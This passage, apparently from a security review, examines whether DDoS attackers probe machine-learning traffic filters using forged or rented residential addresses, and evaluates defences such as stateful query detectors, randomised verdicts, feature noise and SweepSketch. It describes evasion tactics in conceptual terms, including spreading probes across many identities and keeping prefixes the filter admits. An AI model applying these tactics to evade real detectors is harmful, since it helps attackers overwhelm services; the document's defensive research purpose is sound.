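Reflection attacks, which depend on forging the victim's address, rose in 2020 and fell in 2021 in all five data sets that Hiesgen and colleagues studied. Netscout, a protection company, reported a further 17% fall in 2022 and credited a campaign to stop networks from letting forged packets out. But attacks rose again in 2023 in four of the five data sets, so any effect of the campaign may have been temporary. Industry reports from around 2022 were also divided, with two describing an increase in reflection attacks and three a decrease.

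In Netscout's data, direct floods have outnumbered reflection attacks since the second quarter of 2021. Direct floods can carry forged or real source addresses, so this shift doesn't measure how much forgery has declined.

Hiesgen's team included employees of Netscout and of Akamai, another protection company, so the researchers had access to data that outsiders rarely get. They could also measure how many targets each source missed. The telescopes and decoys together had recorded only 23% of the targets in Netscout's sample, and that sample included only 2% to 6% of the targets that any one telescope or group of decoys had recorded.

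More seriously for a filter that classifies traffic by source, telescopes can't detect the most useful forgeries. If an attacker forges only the addresses of a server's regular visitors, the server's replies go to those visitors and never reach the telescope. The test for private addresses would also find nothing. The clearest example in the measurements described so far is the 2015 attack on B-root, in which part of the flood carried the addresses of resolvers that had queried the server before. Recognising such an attack requires a record of the server's visitors, which outside researchers seldom have.

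Hiesgen and colleagues' data end in mid-2023, so they can't show how common forged floods are now. CAIDA's more recent tests show that many networks still let forged packets out, but they don't measure how often attackers send them.

### Rotating through real addresses

The evidence from 2026 is much stronger for borrowed addresses. A residential proxy service rents out household internet connections. The renter's traffic passes through a device in someone's home, often without the owner's knowledge, and reaches its destination under that home's address. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) explains that these addresses come from blocks belonging to consumer internet providers. The renter therefore appears to use the same providers as a website's customers.

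In July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut, a proxy service owned by a publicly traded Israeli company. *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (Krebs, 2026) reports that security firms had linked the service to a network of at least two million hijacked devices, many of them smart TVs and streaming boxes. Renters mostly used the devices to copy websites in bulk, commit advertising fraud and take over accounts.

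In November, Google and its partners dismantled another network, made up of more than 1.3 million television boxes that came with malicious software already installed, as Krebs (2026) reports in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*. Google's threat researchers blamed the manufacturer, and Google took legal action to shut down the servers that controlled the boxes. People involved in the operation expected it to cut off access to more than 10 million other compromised devices.

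The Digital Citizens Alliance, an advocacy group, gives a larger figure, claiming that proxy services have used 20 million internet connections in the United States (Muncaster, 2026, *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services*). These counts shouldn't be added together, because several proxy services resold the same television boxes. A household whose address changes can also appear more than once in a count of addresses.

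The takedowns show that attackers can rent real addresses on a huge scale, but they provide much less evidence of how any one renter chose addresses or whether a filter's decisions influenced the choice. A renter may change address every few requests just to stay below a fixed limit on requests per address, which involves no learned model.

Web scraping provides the best evidence that renters of residential proxies want to get past detectors. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* cites a finding by Hanzawa and colleagues that scrapers increasingly use these proxies to defeat commercial anti-bot defences. Presumably these defences are less likely to flag household addresses than data-centre addresses. If so, renters are choosing addresses that help them avoid detection, though they could do this from general knowledge without probing a particular detector.

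*FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that devices in the NetNut network also carried variants of Mirai, a family of malware that makes hijacked devices flood a target. The same television box could therefore relay a renter's web requests and take part in a flood. This doesn't show that anyone used the proxy service to learn which boxes' traffic a filter would let through.

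Borrowed addresses may also have a good traffic history. Hsu and Pearce (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, found that fewer than 2% of active IPv4 addresses carry more than 40% of the traffic. Hundreds or thousands of users can share one such address. By these figures, these addresses carry on average more than 30 times as much traffic as other active addresses. A filter that ranks sources by their usual share of traffic would therefore favour any hijacked device behind a shared address. Hsu works partly at Akamai, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but the finding makes address-based blocking harder to sell.

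### Changing tactics after a block

Shared addresses also make it harder to tell whether an attacker has adapted. If a filter blocks one kind of traffic from an address and a different kind arrives a minute later, the sender may have changed tactics, or the new traffic may come from someone else who shares the address.

Hiesgen and colleagues' data provide a little indirect evidence about whether attackers switch methods when one fails. Only 1.57% of the targets in their data suffered both a randomly forged flood and a reflection attack on the same day, and the share would probably be higher if attackers often switched between the two. However, the telescopes and decoys couldn't detect a switch to hijacked machines using their own addresses, which may be the more natural change. A pair of attacks on the same day also doesn't show that a filter stopped the earlier one. Hosting companies were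 prominent among the targets hit by both, and Hiesgen and colleagues suggest that attackers may combine methods to overcome the protection these companies usually offer.

About 86% of the large floods from 2006 that Mao and colleagues confirmed ended within an hour, which left little time for a human attacker to try something else. An automated attacker could adapt much faster.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) gives a more direct account, based on Facebook's defences against spam. It describes four layers of checks, which look for automation, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and forbidden content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them, so they have to try many different ways around the checks. Even identical posts can get different responses, such as a ban, a puzzle to prove that the user is human, or no immediate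 action. One member of the research team worked at Facebook's parent company, so the description probably reflects inside knowledge. But the paper doesn't report how many spammers changed tactics or how often the changes worked. A spammer with an account also gets far more feedback than someone flooding a server under forged addresses.

Criminal services also adapt to the police. In 2022, US authorities seized a domain connected to NightmareStresser, a site that sold DDoS floods, but they had to seize the site itself in September 2026 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). Court documents tie the site to hundreds of attacks since 2022, and security experts say it had more than 550,000 users. The court figure may include only attacks that investigators could document. Neither figure shows whether the site's operators changed their floods when a filter stopped them.

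### Do real attackers test learned models?

None of these measurements or accounts of seizures documents an attacker deliberately testing a learned traffic filter, whether from forged or real addresses. There is also little public evidence from other kinds of detector. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* argues that the evidence is scarce because criminals have easier options than the optimisation methods researchers study.

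Apruzzese and colleagues studied how criminals try to evade a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake web pages that steal passwords. During July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages meant to imitate the most targeted sites. The researchers went through about half of these until they had found 100 that someone might have altered to fool the detector. Of those, 25 had a company name in a changed style, 23 had a blurred logo and 20 had a cropped image, all simple changes that don't require computing gradients.

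They argue on economic grounds that an attacker won't use a sophisticated method when blurring a logo works. The head of AI at Sophos, a security company, said in a discussion they quote that the mathematical optimisation takes little effort compared with the engineering needed to produce many different attacks that don't share an obvious identifying feature.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) examines four supposed real-world cases from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, none of which concerned network traffic. Three came from security researchers. In the fourth, the only criminal case, fraudsters used doctored face images to get past an identity check in China's tax system. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) draws mostly on the same catalogue and notes that in some cases academics had attacked working systems without malice.

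However, an attacker can test a model without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes to malware and keep the best one. Apruzzese and colleagues' own account of a 2021 competition supports this. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them, and the detectors returned a probability for each submission. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners relied on their knowledge of web pages and needed only 320 queries, though the work took two people 42 days. Another contestant, working alone, needed 608 queries and 12 days.

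An attacker can try forged source addresses and keep the ones the detector lets through, without computing any gradients. Evidence that criminals prefer simple methods therefore gives little reassurance about forged identities. The attacker's main obstacle is still finding out which addresses got through.

### Would successful probing leave a trace?

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because victims can't be expected to notice them. A successful probe looks like ordinary traffic to the filter, so it raises no alarm. The phishing study has the same weakness. Its sample came from pages that the detector was unsure about, so a page that fooled the detector completely would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that the only way to be certain how an evasive page was made would be to ask the person who made it. In their poster for *Real Attackers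 Don't Compute Gradients*, they write that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for better forensic methods.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that probing is conspicuous because an attacker usually fails many times before succeeding. In its tests on an image classifier, an attack without inside knowledge needed an average of 63 queries. Successive queries were very similar, so anyone monitoring for such a series should be able to spot it. But these tests assumed a single user, and an attacker who rents residential proxies could send every probe from a different household.

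Failed probes against a traffic filter are also easy to miss. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 prefixes and the filter blocks 900 of them. An operator might notice 900 unexplained drops on a quiet day, but not among the millions of packets the filter drops during a flood.

To recognise deliberate testing, an operator would need to record the filter's verdict on each source and then see the attack shift towards the sources that had passed. Even then, the operator would have to rule out simpler explanations, such as blocked machines moving on to another target. Telescopes and decoys don't record these verdicts. The website's operator or its protection company could, but neither has much reason to publish evidence that an attacker had learned to get past its filter.

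## Defences against probing

A filter that keeps a record of past traffic can search it for an attacker's failed probes. Operators can also hide the filter's decisions, judge traffic by something the sender can't easily change, or make new identities harder to obtain. These measures add to the checks on forged addresses and the more robust training described earlier.

### Remembering earlier queries

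A stateful detector records past queries and flags a new one that is suspiciously similar to them. Researchers have mostly developed this idea for image classifiers that anyone can query over the internet. To make such a classifier mislabel a particular picture, an attacker typically submits thousands of slightly different copies, which ordinary users rarely do, and watches how the answers change.

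Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a detector that keeps a separate record of the pictures each account submits (*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, 2019). A neural network converts each picture into 256 numbers, so that similar-looking pictures get similar numbers. The detector finds the 50 earlier pictures closest to the new one and flags the new one if their average distance from it is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. When the detector flags a picture, the operator closes the account.

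Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one set off an average of 288 detections and the other 6,377 before producing one misclassified picture, so an attacker would need about that many accounts. Chen and colleagues also designed attacks to evade their detector. The most effective one succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 detections. The detector therefore makes an attack more expensive without preventing it. The added expense depends on the price of an account, which Chen and colleagues assume requires something like a credit card, a phone number or a fee to open.

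At the highest query rate that Google's image service then allowed, a record of one user's queries over 100 hours would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost the provider $0.14 a month. A longer record slows down an attacker who has only one account and must wait for old queries to expire. With a 100-hour record, avoiding all 97 detections would take more than a year. But as Chen and colleagues point out, storing queries for longer than necessary can put users' privacy at risk.

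### Limits on each sender

This detector needs 50 earlier queries from an account before it can flag the next one. An attacker who sends 20 queries from each of 1,000 identities stays below that number on every account but still collects 20,000 observations, more than the 14,720 that the faster of the two standard attacks needed on average.

An attacker can get around a per-sender limit by using many identities. If each identity is allowed L requests, an attacker with N identities can make N × L requests. Halving the limit doubles the number of identities the attacker needs, but it also halves the number of requests each customer can make. At 20 requests per device, the two million hijacked devices that security firms linked to NetNut could have made 40 million requests.

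The alternative is to compare queries from all senders. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) does this for images. It computes a hash, a short code, for each of many overlapping runs of pixels, and keeps 50 of these codes as the image's fingerprint. A small change to the image leaves most of the codes the same. If a new fingerprint shares enough codes with any stored one, Blacklight rejects the query, whichever account sent it.

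Blacklight typically detected an attack within two to six queries. In four of the five attacks tested, it flagged more than 90% of the attacker's queries, compared with under 2% for the per-account detector. When the operator rejected every flagged query and the attacker kept trying, none of the attacks succeeded against Blacklight, while 78% to 100% succeeded against the per-account detector.

The figure is under 2% because the per-account detector clears an account's record after each detection and then needs about 50 more queries before it can flag another, so it can't flag more than about one query in 50. Its designers relied on closing accounts rather than flagging a large share of queries. The comparison shows that closing accounts fails against an attacker who can easily replace them, but not that the detector is bad at recognising similar pictures.

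*MalProtect* (2023) protects malware detectors with a query record shared across accounts, because an attacker can open many of them. When the record is full, it discards only the oldest queries. Blacklight deletes its whole record every day or two, which helps an attacker who is willing to wait.

### Innocent queries that look alike

Comparing all users' queries can also cause more false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises detectors that compare individual queries, because legitimate queries can be unexpectedly similar. For example, a security camera may submit hundreds of nearly identical pictures of the same street.

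*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) describes a detector that tries to separate these cases in two phases. The first phase groups similar queries, with some randomness in the comparison to make it harder for an attacker to predict. The second looks at how confident the classifier was about each picture in a group. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the confidence scores tend to drift in one direction. The camera's pictures don't depend on the answers, so their scores should show no such pattern. The detector runs a standard statistical test for correlation over time and flags the group if it finds any. The test needs at least 15 similar queries.

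Each test mixed 1,000 attack queries with 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. The tests covered five attacks on each of two image datasets, and the table shows the averages.

| Detector | Attack queries caught, CIFAR-10 | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries caught, ImageNet | False alarms, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
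| Two-phase detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The printed definitions of these rates can't be right, because they give both as shares of the flagged queries, which would make each pair add up to 100%. The false-alarm rate is probably the share of innocent pictures that the detector flagged, because Blacklight's 31% is close to the 29% of innocent pictures that were camera stills, and Lee and colleagues say the stills caused most of its false alarms.

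On that reading, the two-phase detector is a clear improvement, but a false alarm rate of 6% would still be far too high for a network. At the small site in Axelsson's example, with 100,000 events a day, it would mean about 6,000 false alarms a day.

Researchers have published several ways to evade stateful detectors, so testing only against attackers who ignore the detector isn't enough. Lee and colleagues tested attackers who adapt to it, using 20 pictures from each dataset. None succeeded against the first phase within 50,000 queries, although the same attacks need only about 20,000 to 35,000 without a defence. Against Blacklight, 35% and 55% of the adapted attacks succeeded on ImageNet. These results are encouraging, but Lee and colleagues didn't test an attacker who tries to hide the drift that the second phase checks for.

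Speed is another obstacle. The two-phase detector needed very little memory, about 25 megabytes at most, but on the larger pictures it took 1.2 minutes to process roughly 30,000 queries using four processor cores, or about 400 a second. The flood that Goldstein and colleagues simulated sent 40,000 requests a second. Traffic records are smaller than pictures, so a version for networks might run much faster, but these measurements don't show whether it would be fast enough.

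### From pictures to traffic

All of these detectors were built for pictures or malware. In network traffic, similarity is weaker evidence of probing, because customers who open the same web page send almost the same request. A detector that compared requests without regard to their source would find thousands of close matches on an ordinary day.

Someone testing source identities can also send the same ordinary request under many identities and see which ones pass, rather than improving a request little by little as someone altering a picture would. No request in that first round depends on an earlier answer, so the two-phase detector may have no drift to find.

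Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their detector protects a particular picture, but an attacker who needs only some picture to be misclassified can submit unrelated ones until the classifier makes a mistake. Their classifier was 92% accurate, so this should take about 13 attempts. A filter that admits a tenth of an attacker's prefixes is even easier to get past this way, taking about ten attempts on average.

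An operator could instead watch for an attack shifting towards sources that the detector had let through during probing. This shift would appear too late to stop the probing, but perhaps in time to block the flood. None of these studies tested such a detector.

### Hiding and delaying the verdict

An operator who can't recognise probes can try to make their results useless. The most direct way would be to respond identically to admitted and rejected traffic, but a filter can't do that and still serve customers while blocking attackers. Anyone who receives replies can see whether the page they requested arrived. Removing error messages only makes a rejection harder to distinguish from a lost packet or an overloaded server.

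Delaying the response gives an attacker less information. Chen and colleagues measured how much an attacker could learn from the moment an account closes, using bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the operator closes accounts immediately, they estimate that an efficient attacker learns about 5.6 bits per account about which pictures the detector treats as similar. If the operator waits until the number of queries reaches the next power of two, the attacker learns at most 4.4 bits. However, waiting also allows extra queries from each account, so an attacker who doesn't care about learning this information may need only half as many accounts.

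They also suggest more frequent closing points, each 10% later than the last. The attacker then gets at most 10% more queries per account, and their best attack would still need about 88 accounts instead of 97. However, an attacker could learn up to 6.7 bits per account under this schedule, which is no lower than their estimate for immediate closure, so the calculation doesn't show that the more frequent schedule hides anything.

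A delay would do more harm in a filter than in an image service, because a filter admits more of the flood while it waits, whereas an image service only gives away a few more answers.

The operator could also mislead the attacker by returning false answers. Li and colleagues considered this for Blacklight, but it requires more computing and record-keeping, and the operator has to make sure that no false answer gives a real attacker the result they want. They chose to reject flagged queries instead.

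### Random verdicts

Liu and colleagues suggest adding randomness to the detector so that an attacker has to find a disguise that works against many versions of the model at once. They leave this for future work, and there is some reason to doubt it would help, since their attack worked despite some wrong feedback.

A little randomness doesn't help much. In the earlier example, the filter's verdicts are fixed, and it admits traffic from 100 of an attacker's 1,000 prefixes. Suppose it reverses a share of its verdicts at random, separately for each packet. The table shows how much of the attack traffic gets through when the attacker keeps only the prefixes that passed.

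| Verdicts reversed | First attempt | After one selection | After two selections | In the long run | Packets dropped from favoured customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 14% | 66% | 93% | 95% | 5% |
| 30% | 34% | 38% | 45% | 70% | 30% |

Reversing 5% of verdicts adds roughly one round of probing for the attacker. Reversing 30% slows selection considerably, but also lets in a third of the attack from the start and drops almost a third of the packets from customers the filter is supposed to protect. The filter keeps dropping customers' packets after the attacker has finished probing.

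### Adding noise to mislead the prober

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, propose a defence against their own "silent probing" and two other kinds of attack. They call it Adaptive Feature Poisoning, although it doesn't involve training data. It monitors signs such as response time and processor use. When these depart from normal, it finds the features whose recent values have also changed and adds random noise to them before the classifier reads them. If x is the measured value of a feature and δ is how far the feature has moved from normal, the classifier receives

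x + u, where u is a random number between −ε and ε, and ε = ε₀ + α × δ.

Here ε₀ is the minimum amount of noise, and α sets how strongly the defence reacts. A 600-byte packet might enter the classifier as 603 bytes, but the packet itself doesn't change.

This noise probably wouldn't mislead a silent prober, who measures response time and processor use, because changing a recorded length from 600 to 603 bytes affects neither. It could mislead a prober who sees verdicts, but only by changing some of them, which would also affect detection. Ennaji and colleagues write that they alter only features that don't directly affect classification, but then the prober would see the same verdicts as before.

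The defence was tested on a random forest, using 1,314,720 flows for the first two attacks in the table and 100 flows for the third. The boundary attack searches for small changes that reverse the model's classification.

| Attack | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, with defence | Attacks caught, no defence | Attacks caught, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
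| Transfer from a substitute model | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Boundary attack | 17% | 90% | 10% | 1% |

The defended detector caught fewer attacks in all three tests, although Ennaji and colleagues present its higher accuracy as a success. Accuracy rose because most of the flows were benign. In the large test, 89.1% of flows were benign, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been 89.1% accurate. Under silent probing, the defended detector did little better. It caught 3% of the attacks, and its accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about as many legitimate flows as it caught attacks.

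The other results also contain inconsistencies. For the transfer attack, the text gives the improved accuracy as 89.1%, but the table gives 61.5%. In the boundary test, the figures before the defence fit a sample of about 90 benign flows and ten attacks. On that sample, a detector that passed every flow would score 90%, and no detector could catch exactly 1% of the attacks.

Ennaji and colleagues also report an accuracy of 99.25% when the defence activates only on suspicion. But it activated for only 100 of the 1.3 million flows, and the detector had scored 99.25% before any attack. The result shows that the defence seldom disturbs normal traffic, but it doesn't show that the defence stops attackers. The defence adds less than 6% to the detector's running time.

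The defence wasn't tested against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker might be able to average out much of the noise it adds, because the noise is as likely to raise a value as to lower it. If the attacker could measure the noise's effects at all, averaging 100 readings would reduce the typical error to a tenth. The more basic problem is that the defence did badly even against attackers who didn't know about it.

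### Ignoring the source

An attacker gains nothing by changing source addresses if the detector ignores them. *SweepSketch* (Yan, Du and colleagues, September 2026) uses only the destinations and arrival times of packets to detect carpet bombing, a flood that spreads traffic over all the addresses in a block so that no single machine receives enough to set off an alarm. Attackers often use forged sources or reflection in these floods.

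The detector keeps a score C for each block of 256 destination addresses and divides time into windows of about four seconds. Roughly speaking, a packet adds 38 to the score if its destination address has not yet received one in the current window, and subtracts 26 if it has. The score can't fall below zero. An alarm requires a score of at least 74, which packets to two new addresses in a row are enough to reach.

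Some legitimate services always spread their traffic evenly, so the score alone isn't enough. SweepSketch also requires the number of newly contacted addresses to reach both a fixed minimum and twice the block's recent average. It tests separately for sudden jumps in volume and computes a parallel set of scores for larger blocks.

Yan and colleagues tested the design on 71 recordings of real attacks made between 2023 and 2026. The design found all 55 attacked blocks and falsely flagged one other, for an F1 of 0.991. Four methods that look for suspicious sources scored at most 0.049 in the main comparison and at most 0.096 with other amounts of memory.

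That contrast exaggerates the advantage, because the methods had different tasks. SweepSketch had to identify 55 blocks, while the source-based methods had to identify about 2.5 million individual addresses. The best source-based method was right about 96% of the addresses it flagged, but it found only 2.5% of the total. In a fairer test, the researchers gave every attack packet a new random source address. SweepSketch's results stayed exactly the same, as its design guarantees, while the source-based methods detected almost nothing.

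An older method that measures how evenly traffic is spread over destinations scored 0.956, and the difference from SweepSketch was too small to be statistically reliable. Most of the benefit seems to come from looking at destinations rather than from SweepSketch's particular design. SweepSketch's clearer advantage is speed. It raised an alarm before the end of 95.6% of simulated half-second attacks.

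### An attacker who knows the design

Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole design and every setting. They searched 9,415 attack strategies and found one that their original detector missed in all five trials. They then added more checks, including one that compares activity across blocks. The revised detector caught every strategy above a stated minimum size and speed by the time the attack had reached half of its targets. The researchers acknowledge that it still misses narrow or slow attacks. Because they revised the detector after seeing what defeated it, its success against these strategies is weaker evidence that it would catch others.

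SweepSketch's false alarms were tolerable at its intended scale. In about eight hours of benign traffic, it raised ten, all for the same busy local network. Blocks belonging to a newly seen content delivery network also set off alarms during their first minute. On an internet backbone with hundreds of times more active blocks than SweepSketch had room for, 2,481 benign blocks set off alarms and its F1 score fell to 0.05. The researchers ran the detector on recorded and simulated traffic but couldn't test it on live traffic.

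SweepSketch is hard to fool with forged sources because a carpet-bombing attack has to spread traffic across the address block. An attacker could avoid the alarm by concentrating traffic on a few machines, but the attack would no longer be carpet bombing.

The same approach is less useful to the owner of a single web server, because an attack on one server has only one destination and so has no spread to measure. SweepSketch also flags a block of addresses without identifying the packets to drop. A filter still has to distinguish customers from attackers, and if it can't use the source, it needs some other difference between them.

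### Making identities expensive

An operator who has to judge by source can try to make each new identity cost more. If an identity costs c and gives an attacker n observations, collecting M observations costs

M × c / n.

The price of an identity matters as much as the limit on its use. If each identity allows 20 observations, an attacker needs 1,000 identities to make 20,000 observations. Those identities cost $10 in total at one cent each, and $10,000 at $10 each.

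Verifying source addresses is the least demanding defence. The server, or a machine in front of it, completes a TCP handshake before treating a source as genuine. This excludes most forgers and limits the attacker to machines they control or rent. The check adds an exchange of packets and some work for every new connection, including those in a flood. It can't be used on traffic that has no handshake, and it doesn't stop attacks from hijacked machines.

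Requiring an account is a stronger defence if accounts are difficult to open. Chen and colleagues judged attacks mainly by how many accounts they needed, and even their best attack needed 97. They also calculated that, at Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, an attacker using one account and avoiding detection would pay about $1,500 for a single misclassified picture, compared with about $20 without the detector. This assumes that the detector remembers each user's last 10,000 queries. However, few websites could charge visitors for each request.

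Ordinary users bear much of the burden of these measures because a popular website has far more customers than attackers. If each account takes $10 in money or trouble to open, an attack that needs 1,000 accounts becomes $10,000 harder to mount, but a site with a million users imposes a total burden of $10 million on them. Accounts tied to a phone number or bank card also let the operator connect visits to a named person, and they shut out people who have neither or who need to remain anonymous. A stateful detector further reduces privacy by keeping a history of what each person did.

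Treating the address as the identity avoids some of these privacy problems but is unfair to people who share one. If 1,000 people share an address with a limit of 20 requests, there is one request for every 50 of them, and blocking the address cuts off all 1,000. If the filter rejects only the suspicious request, as Blacklight does, an innocent user loses only that request. But the filter must then recognise each individual probe without relying on the sender's reputation.
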